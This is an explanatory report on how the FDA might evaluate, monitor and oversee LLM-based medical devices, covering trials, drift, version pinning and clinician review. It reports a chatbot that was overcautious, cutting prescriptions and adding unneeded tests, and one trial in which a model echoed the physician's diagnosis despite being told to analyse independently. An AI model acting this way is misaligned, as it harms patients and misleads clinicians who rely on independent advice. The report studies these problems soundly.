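The least demanding test is retrospective evaluation, in which the company runs the product on past cases and may add synthetic ones where real cases are scarce. The symptom app could answer old messages from patients whose eventual diagnosis is known. But if the app asked one of those patients about recent travel and the record did not mention it, nobody could answer.

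In shadow deployment, the app might run beside a nurses' telephone line, with its advice hidden from callers. This would test the app on current cases, although callers would be answering the nurse's questions instead of the app's. The Chamber wants the FDA to give examples of when evidence from shadow deployment would be enough to support a review.

In standardized patient interactions, trained actors play patients. The company can have 20 actors present the same illness and check whether the app asks the right questions and gives the same advice each time. Unlike the actors, however, a real patient may not know which facts matter.

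Clinicians can also judge the app's advice on real cases, with or without knowing its source. In the Nigerian study, however, physicians' assessment depended on whether they had met the patients.

The most demanding approach is a prospective study, which follows people as they use the product and may randomly assign them to use it. Only this kind of study would show whether users of the app who needed an ambulance called one. A prospective study seems appropriate for the app because it ranks high on the grid and nobody checks its advice, though the FDA has not said which products would need one.

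The FDA also asks how large these studies should be. If the app's maker wants 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2% of emergencies, it needs about 150 emergencies with no misses (3 ÷ 0.02). If one user in 100 has an emergency, the company has to follow about 15,000 users. With one miss, it needs about 240 emergencies. Actors and old records can supply 150 emergencies much sooner because the company chooses the cases, which is a practical reason to use them first.

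### How far research lags behind the models

Hardly any published research on medical LLMs reaches the more demanding end of the FDA's list. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 2.5% described a randomized, controlled or prospective study, and 84 records (0.7%) were randomized trials. The share was 0.7% both for work on benchmark validity and for work on safety guardrails, the topics where regulators most need evidence from use.

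The researchers also measured the gap between a model's release and the publication of a study of it. The average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026. The median gap was 21 months for randomized trials and three months for preprints.

The time trials take does not seem to be the main reason for the gap. Of the randomized trials that named a model, 62% tested a model family that its developer no longer updates. Trials of families still in development used models about as recent as those in other studies, although there were only 22 such trials. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that researchers could largely close the gap by choosing newer models or designing trials that let them replace the model.

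The figures may exaggerate the lag somewhat because they group "ChatGPT" with GPT-3.5, and researchers who wrote only "ChatGPT" may have used a newer model. Only half of the randomized trials gave enough detail to identify the version they tested. For the rest, a regulator could not tell whether the results apply to the product under review.

### When members of the public ask

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with the people using them in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever sources they normally would.

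When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without an LLM. Neither standard benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted this failure, which is a problem for the FDA's idea of automating some tests with virtual patients.

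The participants were acting out scenarios, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well people would do with a current chatbot. It is stronger evidence about how to test one, because a company that tested only the model would have expected far better results than its users got.

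The 2025 Chinese hospital experiment described earlier involved real patients. Chen and colleagues estimate that, among patients who used the chatbot, it lowered the chance of receiving a prescription by 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by 16 points. Total spending did not change, and the researchers found no sign of worse short-term health. Patients with access were, if anything, slightly less likely to return within two weeks, but they reported being less satisfied and less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

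A benchmark that scored one answer at a time would probably have missed this effect. Each warning about an antibiotic or suggestion of a blood test may be reasonable on its own. The effect appears only when someone counts the chatbot's recommendations over many patients and compares them with what good clinicians would recommend for the same patients. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to developers' fear of liability, since a developer risks a lawsuit over a bad medicine but does not pay for an unnecessary test.

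A chatbot can therefore also be too cautious. The FDA's proposal would count sending everybody to hospital as harm, and the Chamber wants the grid to reflect both too much and too little escalation. If a chatbot with ChatGPT's 230 million weekly health users sent one in 1,000 of them to hospital unnecessarily, that would be 230,000 extra visits a week. If one in 100,000 users had an emergency and the chatbot wrongly reassured them, 2,300 people a week would stay at home when they needed urgent care. A company can reduce either number by letting the other rise, so a regulator should ask for both.

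### The dispute over "competency"

The FDA calls its proposal a competency-based approach and compares it with the way medicine assesses doctors. Examiners test a sample of a medical student's knowledge, not every case the student might meet, and supervisors watch the student at work before the student gets a licence. Innolitics notes that the FDA cites several similar academic proposals, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel.

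The Chamber opposes the word "competency", which it thinks wrongly suggests a general, human-like ability, and part of the idea behind it. It wants makers to test the specific tasks a product is meant to perform, such as gathering information from a patient, recognising when to escalate, and responding as new facts emerge. The results should show where the product works, where it fails and what remains uncertain.

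For a narrow product, the two sides would run much the same tests. The Chamber's tasks overlap heavily with the FDA's ten elements, and the FDA would assess each product for its intended use. Lenz thinks benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and doubts that new names make anything clearer.

They differ more over a broad product, whose maker cannot list every task. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) argued that the FDA's usual method, which requires proof for very specific clinical purposes, would not work for generative AI. A regulator could refuse to approve broad products, which would be safer but would leave people with general chatbots that nobody has reviewed. To approve them, it would have to test some abilities and infer the rest.

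That inference is safer for a doctor than for an LLM. An examiner can assume that a doctor who recognises a heart attack knows to call an ambulance. In the British trial, the models usually named a relevant condition but often chose the wrong level of care. The FDA's list covers this gap because it tests danger recognition separately from knowledge, but it cannot cover gaps that nobody has thought to look for. The Chamber is therefore right that a good score should count only for the abilities a company has tested.

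The comparison with doctors also raises a legal question, because US states, not the FDA, license clinicians. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. The FDA says the paper does not address whether the agency would need new powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

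## Keeping control after release

A test result describes one version of a product, as used by the people in the test. Makers of LLM products keep editing the instructions, reference documents and safeguards around the model, and the foundation model's owner may update the model itself. Users find new purposes for the product, and the patients can change too, for example when a hospital extends a tool from its adult wards to its children's clinic. One-time approval cannot cover these changes because the regulator has seen only the earlier version.

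The American Hospital Association told the FDA that the agency's device rules do not yet fully account for drift, a change in performance over time (AHA, 2025).

LLMs may drift differently from older software. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, explain that a predictive model, such as one for sepsis, learns from a particular group of patients. Hospitals know to expect its performance to decline as new patients come to differ from that group. An LLM isn't trained for one task in one group of patients, so a hospital can't assume that it will steadily get worse. The researchers still expect LLMs to behave differently with different populations, in ways that are hard to predict.

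### One update, step by step

In a hypothetical example, patients send a hospital 10,000 messages a month, of which 100 are urgent. The hospital buys an FDA-authorized tool that flags urgent messages so that a nurse can call those patients the same day. A small company makes the tool and runs it on a large developer's foundation model. The tool flags 500 messages a month, including 95 of the 100 urgent ones. Then the developer updates the model, and the tool starts to miss ten urgent messages a month instead of five.

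| Step | Who has the information | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| The model changes | The developer knows what it changed and when | The developer can keep the old version available |
| Somebody notices | The maker, if it gets notice or keeps testing; the hospital, if it traces missed messages | The maker or the hospital can investigate |
| Somebody retests the tool | The maker has the test cases; the hospital has recent messages and knows what happened to the patients | The maker can test the tool for all customers, the hospital only for itself |
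| Somebody decides whether the FDA must review the change | The maker has the test results | The maker decides first; the FDA can disagree if it learns of the change |
| Somebody withdraws the tool | The hospital knows about harm to its own patients; the maker hears from all its customers | The hospital can switch it off locally, the maker everywhere; the FDA can order a recall in serious cases |

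The model's developer knows about the update first, but it cannot see the hospital's patients and may not know that the tool exists. The tool's maker finds out only if its contract requires notice or its tests show a difference. Kellogg and colleagues warn that outsiders may not know when a company has changed a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The hospital has the best evidence of harm, because it can see which patients came to its emergency department after the tool left their messages unflagged. But five more such cases among 10,000 messages are easy to overlook, and the hospital's staff have no reason to suspect an update.

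Lenz explains that under the FDA's quality rules, a maker has to verify a released product again when the maker changes its design. Performance can drift without any design change, so the current rules may not require anyone to check for drift. Lenz thinks the FDA may have to amend them.

If the maker does retest the tool, it then has to decide whether it needs the FDA's permission to use the new model. The agency is considering requirements ranging from a note in the maker's quality records to authorization before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Prior authorization would be of little use in this example unless the maker could keep using the old model while it waited.

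The hospital may also hesitate to switch the tool off. If its nurses no longer read every message, it would have to find people at short notice to sort 10,000 a month. Staff can lose skills they stop using, which Kellogg and colleagues say makes it harder to take a failing model offline. They suggest requiring professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI.

### Fixing the version and planning the changes

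Version pinning keeps a product on one named version of a foundation model until the product's maker chooses to switch. In the example, the maker could test the new model while the old one kept sorting patients' messages. The FDA has asked makers how they could detect and respond to a developer's updates, and Covington says the agency's examples include contracts and technical controls. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now, though a small company may have little bargaining power with a large developer. A hospital that runs a downloaded model such as DeepSeek on its own machines doesn't have this problem, because the developer can't change the hospital's copy.

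Users can pin a model version only until its developer retires it. A pinned model lacks guidelines published after its training, unless the maker supplies them. Pinning also does not address changes in the patients or in how people use the tool.

In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new review. An Innolitics consultant described such a plan to the FDA's advisers as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". For the message tool, the plan might allow a new foundation model if, on a fixed test set, the tool still flags at least 95% of urgent messages and no more than 5% of the others. The updated model would fail because it misses 10% of urgent messages.

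As Crowell points out, the maker has to submit the plan with its original application. At that stage it may know little about the models it will want to use in two years. It can partly avoid this problem by specifying the tests a new model must pass instead of the model itself, but the plan then depends on how good the tests are. If the test set is all in English, the maker could follow its plan exactly and still release a model that flags urgent messages correctly but handles messages in Spanish worse than the old one did.

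The change control plan also depends on the product's maker controlling when changes happen. If the model's developer replaces the model without warning, patients will be using the new version before the maker has tested it. For the plan to work with someone else's model, the maker therefore needs to be able to keep using a fixed version (pinning), or at least get advance notice of changes.

### Finding a decline

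The FDA's discussion paper describes three ways to monitor a product in use. The maker could repeat the tests it ran before sale, clinicians could review samples of real cases, and the maker could watch for drift. The law firm Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the maker's own product.

Repeating a benchmark is a good way to detect a sudden change in the model. Suppose the maker keeps 400 urgent messages and runs them through the tool every night. If the old model missed 20 and the new one misses 40, the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Innolitics proposed nightly tests like this to the FDA in 2024, to detect a cloud company changing its model without notice. But the tests will not reveal that the tool mishandles messages about a new drug if none of the 400 mentions it. And if the maker keeps adjusting the tool until it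 passes, the score will become a less and less reliable measure of how the tool handles other messages.

Clinicians who review real messages could spot the new drug, but they would rarely find a missed emergency. After the update, the tool leaves about 9,500 messages unflagged each month, ten of them urgent. A clinician who read 200 of these at random each month would find a missed emergency about once every five months. Before the update, the same review would have found one about every ten months, so clinicians would need years to notice the difference.

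The hospital could do better by starting with patients who came to the emergency department within two days of sending an unflagged message. Only the hospital has those records, so the maker would need its help.

Drift detection usually relies on figures that a computer can track without having the correct answers, such as the number of messages flagged. In the example, that number would fall from 500 to 495. Because it would typically vary by about 20 from month to month by chance, nobody would notice the fall. If the update also removed 60 false alarms, the fall would be visible, but staff might well take it for an improvement.

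Reading long answers takes time, and the FDA has asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Innolitics suggests that instead of grading 10,000 reports themselves, experts could grade 1,000 and use them to set up an LLM as a judge. Kellogg and colleagues also support automatic screening, with people reviewing the cases it flags, but they say the judge needs validation and continuing oversight.

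Suppose the judge misgrades 5% of good answers and 5% of bad ones. If the product's true error rate is 5%, the reported rate will be 9.5%, and if the true rate rises to 10%, the reported rate will be 14%. The maker would still see that the product had become less accurate but would have a poor idea of how often it was wrong. If the judge runs on a model that its developer updates, the reported rate could change even if the product stayed the same.

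### Monitoring capabilities instead of tasks

Hospitals often use one LLM for many tasks, and monitoring each task separately can hide a fault that the tasks share. Kellogg and colleagues propose capability-based monitoring, which groups tasks by the capability they depend on, such as summarizing, translating or answering questions.

The main example is an imagined hospital that uses an LLM to summarize hospital stays, draft notes from conversations and write discharge instructions. Staff occasionally report missing information in all three, but too rarely for any one team to see a pattern. The hospital pools the reports and finds that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length. It can then shorten the input for every summarizing task.

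Combining reports across tasks can make a problem much easier to detect. Suppose each of the three tasks normally produces four reports of missing information a month, and one month each produces seven. A single task would reach seven or more by chance about 11% of the time, so its team would have little reason to investigate. The combined total would rise from 12 to 21, and a total of 21 or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

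Pooling can also hide a problem with one task. If reports about discharge instructions rose from four to ten while the other tasks stayed at four, the total would be 18. A total that high would occur by chance about 6% of the time, but ten reports for one task would do so less than 1% of the time. A hospital that looked only at the total might miss the fault in its discharge instructions. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight.

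The proposal has other gaps. There is still no agreed full list of capabilities, and many important qualities have no validated automatic measure. Staff may also write their own prompts and use them privately, so the hospital doesn't know there is anything to monitor. Kellogg and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report such uses. They have not shown that capability-based monitoring finds more faults than monitoring by task in a real hospital.

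Using one model for several tasks makes some faults easier to fix, since the hospital may be able to correct several tasks at once by changing the instructions, the reference documents or the way it prepares the input. It could also help with errors that affect every site. Kellogg and colleagues want hospitals to pool what they learn about the same models, without necessarily sharing patients' data. They also recommend that when one model shows a weakness, hospitals test related models for it, because developers often train their models on similar material.

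### A confidential file on the foundation model

The maker of the message tool could monitor the tool better with more information about the foundation model. The FDA has suggested a Foundation Model Device Master File, which a model's developer could submit voluntarily. The FDA would keep the contents confidential, and a device maker with the developer's permission could refer to the file in its own application.

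Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to the way the FDA handles drug capsules. A capsule manufacturer may not want to reveal its ingredients to the drug company that buys the capsules, she told MedTech Dive, but the FDA needs to know them to assess the drug.

According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its guardrails, its known failures in healthcare and its benchmark results for different groups of patients. It would also like to know whether audit logs are available and what the developer has promised about notifying others of updates. A promise of notice would help most in the example, because the maker could run its tests before the new model reached patients.

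The comparison with capsules is less helpful here because a capsule's recipe can stay the same for years, while a developer may replace its model several times in one year. The file would therefore need frequent updates, and because its contents are confidential, the hospital might learn nothing from it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) adds that submitting a file would not authorize the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

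Developers may not take part. The FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" this information and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks developers could use the file to attract medical companies as customers. That seems plausible for developers that want medical business, but less so for those that earn little from medicine and would rather keep their training data secret. The EU, by contrast, requires documentation from most developers.

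### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA asks in the paper whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device's benefits and risks, and rely more on monitoring after release. One reason is that nobody can test every possible input before sale.

Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. It says a premarket study tests only one model version on one population, months before launch. Makers also have to pay for the study before they have any revenue, and Innolitics says the cost can bankrupt them. Monitoring can find failures that no study would have predicted. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome because it helps companies get devices through FDA review and builds the testing systems that monitoring would require.

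The point about snapshots is strong for LLMs. Most randomized trials that name a model tested an outdated one, and even the Kenyan trial was too small to detect rare harms. Even a very good premarket study would leave important questions that only wider use could answer.

But monitoring also depends on premarket tests. If the maker of the message tool had never measured how many urgent messages the tool missed, the maker could not tell that ten a month was worse than before. Innolitics accepts that the premarket tests would provide the baseline for later ones.

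Hospitals have supported a version of the trade. In 2025, the American Hospital Association told the FDA in comments on an earlier request that detailed monitoring plans could streamline clearance, according to the magazine 24x7. The association argued that the 510(k) route limits how many uses a maker can seek approval for at once, which slows adoption and raises costs for makers and hospitals. Its members buy these devices, so they would benefit from cheaper and faster approval.

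The association wanted makers to monitor their devices, and to monitor riskier ones more. It told the FDA that some hospitals, especially rural ones, may lack the staff to do this, Healthcare Dive reported. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors, rather than surgeons and other clinicians, to monitor the devices.

Device makers were less keen on new monitoring duties. AdvaMed, their main lobby group, told the FDA in 2025 that existing quality rules provided "robust mechanisms" for monitoring and that duplicate requirements could harm safety and innovation. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* lists the mechanisms industry groups meant, including complaint handling and the control of faulty products. These help once somebody has noticed a problem, but in the example no patient or nurse would know the model had changed.

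The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. This would be a risky rule for LLM products, because a maker could truthfully say that its product never learns from patients while the LLM's developer kept replacing the underlying model.

The industry groups were commenting on AI devices in general, and some makers might accept more monitoring of generative AI if they could sell their products sooner. But if the FDA relaxed its premarket requirements and also followed the industry's 2025 advice on monitoring, patients would have less protection both before and after devices go on sale.

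Patients wanted stronger monitoring, not less evidence before sale. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist with a chronic illness, told the FDA that "approval is not the finish line" and asked that companies disclose when they update their models. Andrea Downing, who runs a patients' rights group, the Light Collective, pointed out that a faulty AI device can lead to extra visits, tests and distress for patients, which ordinary reporting rarely records. A maker that monitored only deaths and injuries would miss these problems.

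### Who bears the risk of the trade

The errors that monitoring finds would already have affected patients. If 200 hospitals used the message tool, the update would cause 1,000 more missed emergencies a month. A nightly test could reveal the problem after about 33 of them, while a yearly test might come after as many as 12,000. In the earlier invented comparison, releasing first was better than waiting for review only if people noticed a harmful product within about 11 months. If monitoring reliably found it within one month, the expected loss from releasing first would fall to 1 unit, compared with 10.8 for waiting. This is a powerful argument for good monitoring, but it doesn't apply to immediate harm that nobody can undo.

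The maker also has less reason to look for problems once the product is on sale. It cannot earn anything from the product until it produces the evidence the FDA requires for approval. After approval, it earns money even while evidence is missing, and a bad result could force it to withdraw the product. A regulator could reverse this by making permission to sell expire on a set date unless the maker has submitted its monitoring results.

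Monitoring already appears weak. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening". Her university does much of its own checking, which smaller hospitals may be unable to do. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents technology companies, told the FDA that few established protocols exist for deciding who should monitor generative AI tools or how. According to the FDA's transcript of its November 2024 advisory meeting, the chair, Ami Bhatt, said that many members were familiar with premarket questions, but that monitoring generative AI would differ from monitoring drugs and other devices.

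Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies for updates about their own devices. This would take few FDA resources, but the company with the most to lose from a decline in a device's performance would decide whether to report it.

The FDA may also lack the power to require monitoring after sale in exchange for less evidence beforehand, a question its paper leaves open. According to Lenz, the proposals for review before sale appear to fit existing processes, but those for monitoring may need new authority. If so, the FDA could lower its evidence requirements immediately but would have to wait for Congress before it could require the monitoring meant to replace them.

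The law may be less of an obstacle if companies cooperate. Covington notes that the FDA approved its first change control plans in 2020, years before Congress explicitly authorized them. A maker that wants approval has good reason to agree to a plan, but once approved it has less reason to keep its promises about monitoring, so the agency would need legal power at that point.

The FDA's earlier guidance on weighing benefits and risks also allowed makers to answer some remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after sale. Lenz, whose firm advises device companies, says the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. That reluctance could frustrate makers of useful products, but it may be reasonable if the FDA doubts that the later evidence will arrive.

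### What the October comments add

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice differed widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Doctors' and hospitals' groups called for manufacturers to take responsibility, Vaidya reported, and the FDA's own position is similar. Under the agency's paper, manufacturers would be responsible for monitoring, with a possible role for clinicians, hospitals and insurers, according to MedTech Dive.

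In the message example, the groups are right that the maker is best placed to run the nightly test and withdraw the tool everywhere. But even if the FDA gave the maker the whole job, the maker would still need hospitals to report which patients later arrived in an emergency department.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model developers and health systems, wants the FDA to base its requirements on a product's safeguards, test results and post-sale controls. This would let the agency give makers credit for good monitoring. The Chamber also opposes letting a product's position on the risk grid automatically determine the type of review. Without that trigger, makers would have more room to negotiate how much evidence they need to provide.

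That negotiation could depend on what kind of uncertainty remains. Premarket testing cannot show how next year's foundation model will behave or what new uses people will find for the message tool, so it makes sense to accept that uncertainty and require monitoring. But the maker can test the current version on old messages to measure how many urgent ones it misses, without risk to any patient. If the FDA let the maker skip that test, patients would bear a risk that the maker could have measured before sale.

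## What human control requires

When people doubt an LLM's reliability, its maker can point to the clinician who checks the output. How much safety the check adds depends on what the clinician does and when.

### Four kinds of control

Imagine a clinic where an LLM decides 1,000 requests a day to renew prescriptions and gets 20 of them wrong.

| Kind of control | What a person does | Effect on the day's 20 errors |
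|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | A clinician reads every decision before it takes effect | Patients never receive the wrong renewals that the clinician catches |
| Supervising with the power to step in | A clinician watches the system work and interrupts it if something looks odd | The clinician stops only the errors that attract attention in time |
| Auditing samples | A clinician checks 50 of the decisions the next morning | There is a 64% chance of finding at least one error, after it has taken effect |
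| Being able to switch the system off | A manager can stop it at any time | All 20 take effect, but the manager can prevent later ones |

In the strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a person approves each output. This is the most time-consuming form of control. At a minute per request, it would take almost 17 hours of clinicians' time a day, compared with 50 minutes for the audit. The off switch takes little time, but nobody will use it until they learn that something is wrong.

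### What a reviewer needs

To catch a wrong prescription renewal, a clinician needs the patient's record as well as the LLM's summary, which may leave out the fact that makes the drug unsafe. The clinician also needs time to read the record, the skill to see the problem, and the authority to reject the renewal without asking a manager.

Reviewers also need an incentive to disagree. Approving an output is usually less work than rejecting it, and may carry less legal risk. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that doctors who disagree with AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

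Somebody must also have authority over the system as a whole. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that each hospital name people who can pause a tool and must order a new audit after any major version change. Many hospitals could not afford much auditing. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, says in the Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that people at large health systems put the cost of properly vetting a complex new algorithm at $300,000 to $500,000.

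### The argument that review makes early release safe

A company that wants to release an LLM product before it knows the error rate can argue from four premises:

1. A clinician reviews every output before it affects a patient.
2. The clinician can recognise a wrong output.
3. The clinician rejects it, even when the model sounds certain.
4. The clinician stays watchful and skilled as the months pass.

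If all four are true, the error rate matters mostly to the clinician, who has more or less to correct.

The argument depends on a clinician reviewing everything. That does not happen with chatbots people use at home, or with systems that act before anyone has read their output. Nor does it happen with a tool that decides what clinicians see, such as one that flags urgent messages, if nobody reads the messages it does not flag. The argument therefore applies mainly to scribes, discharge summaries and advice to clinicians.

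### Errors that reviewers catch

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents that were either assembled by staff from templates or drafted by an LLM, and the analysis included 117 cases. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 LLM drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the record did not support, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly.

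The difference is understandable, because a doctor who has just seen a child will notice if the draft mentions a symptom the child never had, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can read like normal medical prose. The trial's assessors judged none of the discrepancies left in the physicians' final records to be serious. But a trial of 58 drafts could easily miss a rare and dangerous error.

Reviewers catch some kinds of errors more often than others. A hospital can measure this by comparing the model's original drafts with the versions doctors sign. Counting edits isn't enough, since a doctor may rewrite half a draft and still miss its one dangerous mistake.

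### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical advice is harder to check than a note, because the doctor may not already know the answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

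Physicians with the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If the three altered cases accounted for the whole loss, scores fell by about 28 points on each. Yet only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

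The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The researchers also chose how often the advice was wrong, so the result can't be used to estimate how many patients automation bias harms in practice. But it does show that these physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training.

A warning at the moment of decision may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light that combined ratings from three LLMs of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the other models make the same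 error as ChatGPT, however, a doctor may see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) found less sign of harm. The trial gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, and randomly assigned 53 of them to see GPT-5's suggestions after answering alone. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the trial's percentages imply that the 69 were all the initially correct answers, including any that GPT-5 agreed with, so the share of doctors who gave in when GPT-5 contradicted them could be higher.

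These participants more often made the opposite mistake of not following correct advice. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they first got wrong and GPT-5 got right. Reviewers lose much of the tool's benefit if they guard against its errors by distrusting everything it suggests.

Some evidence from real care is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, compared doctors' notes on patients who had and had not used the chatbot. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets of notes, which the researchers consider compelling evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. The comparison would probably miss a doctor who occasionally accepted a bad suggestion.

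### Citations can mislead a reviewer

The FDA's exemption for decision support depends on whether clinicians can check the basis for its advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a similar kind of checking in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama-4 Scout and the sources it cited. They rated whether the sources supported the system's answer and could change their own answer.

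Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no citation supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where a citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Still, the study gives reason not to assume that a list of sources makes review independent. A physician has to judge whether the source supports the answer for this patient, which takes more time and skill than seeing that a source exists.

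### Whether reviewers stay watchful and skilled

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI system failing. The system was not an LLM. Forty-eight doctors and final-year medical students used it to help classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them it was 96% accurate, but its accuracy was 90% in the first ten recordings, then fell to 60%, 50% and zero in the next three sets of ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound also did not match the recording.

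Participants' accuracy with the system fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them judged each recording before seeing the AI's answer, and those unaided judgments did not get worse. The system's answers were therefore leading people to abandon correct ones. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the decline unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked about changes. Participants lost confidence in their own judgment sooner than they lost trust in the system.

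A laboratory task with headphones leaves out the patient and everything else a doctor would know. But a real decline in a model's performance may be slower and subtler than a fall to zero. A hospital should not count on its doctors to notice that an update has made a model worse.

Experience helps radiologists resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

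If skill protects clinicians against bad advice, a tool that erodes their skill also makes them worse at checking its output. The evidence that AI erodes skill is weaker. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, and the AI was not an LLM. For LLMs, *Large language models in emergency medicine education* bases its warnings about trainees' reasoning partly on opinion papers and surveys.

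### Who should answer first

Making doctors commit to their own answer before seeing a model's could reduce deference, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view. In the heart sound experiment, however, judging first did not help. Those who had judged first were right on 52% of the final ten recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

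Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% on written cases, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. The group that saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

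The model's answers in the trial also shifted towards the physician's, even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when it answered first and 48% of the time when it received the physician's view first. A doctor who enters a diagnosis when asking for a second opinion may therefore get the same diagnosis back.

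Giving a model a clinician's notes can make it less accurate. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, ran 61 published cases through 21 versions and settings of eight models. Notes that omitted the correct diagnosis made the models less likely to list it, by 5.4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. Expert notes helped all 21, partly because the models could copy the answer.

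A hospital could have the doctor and the model answer separately, then compare the results. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending disagreements to another clinician who has not seen the case. This process keeps the first two opinions independent but requires extra staff, so it is easier to justify for a possible stroke than for a rash.

### What review leaves uncorrected

If a model is wrong in a share e of cases and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors, the share of cases left wrong is e × (1 − c).

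| Per 10,000 cases | Older model, watchful reviewer | Better model, less watchful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 200 (2%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 160 (80%) | 10 (20%) |
| Errors left | 40 (0.4%) | 40 (0.4%) |
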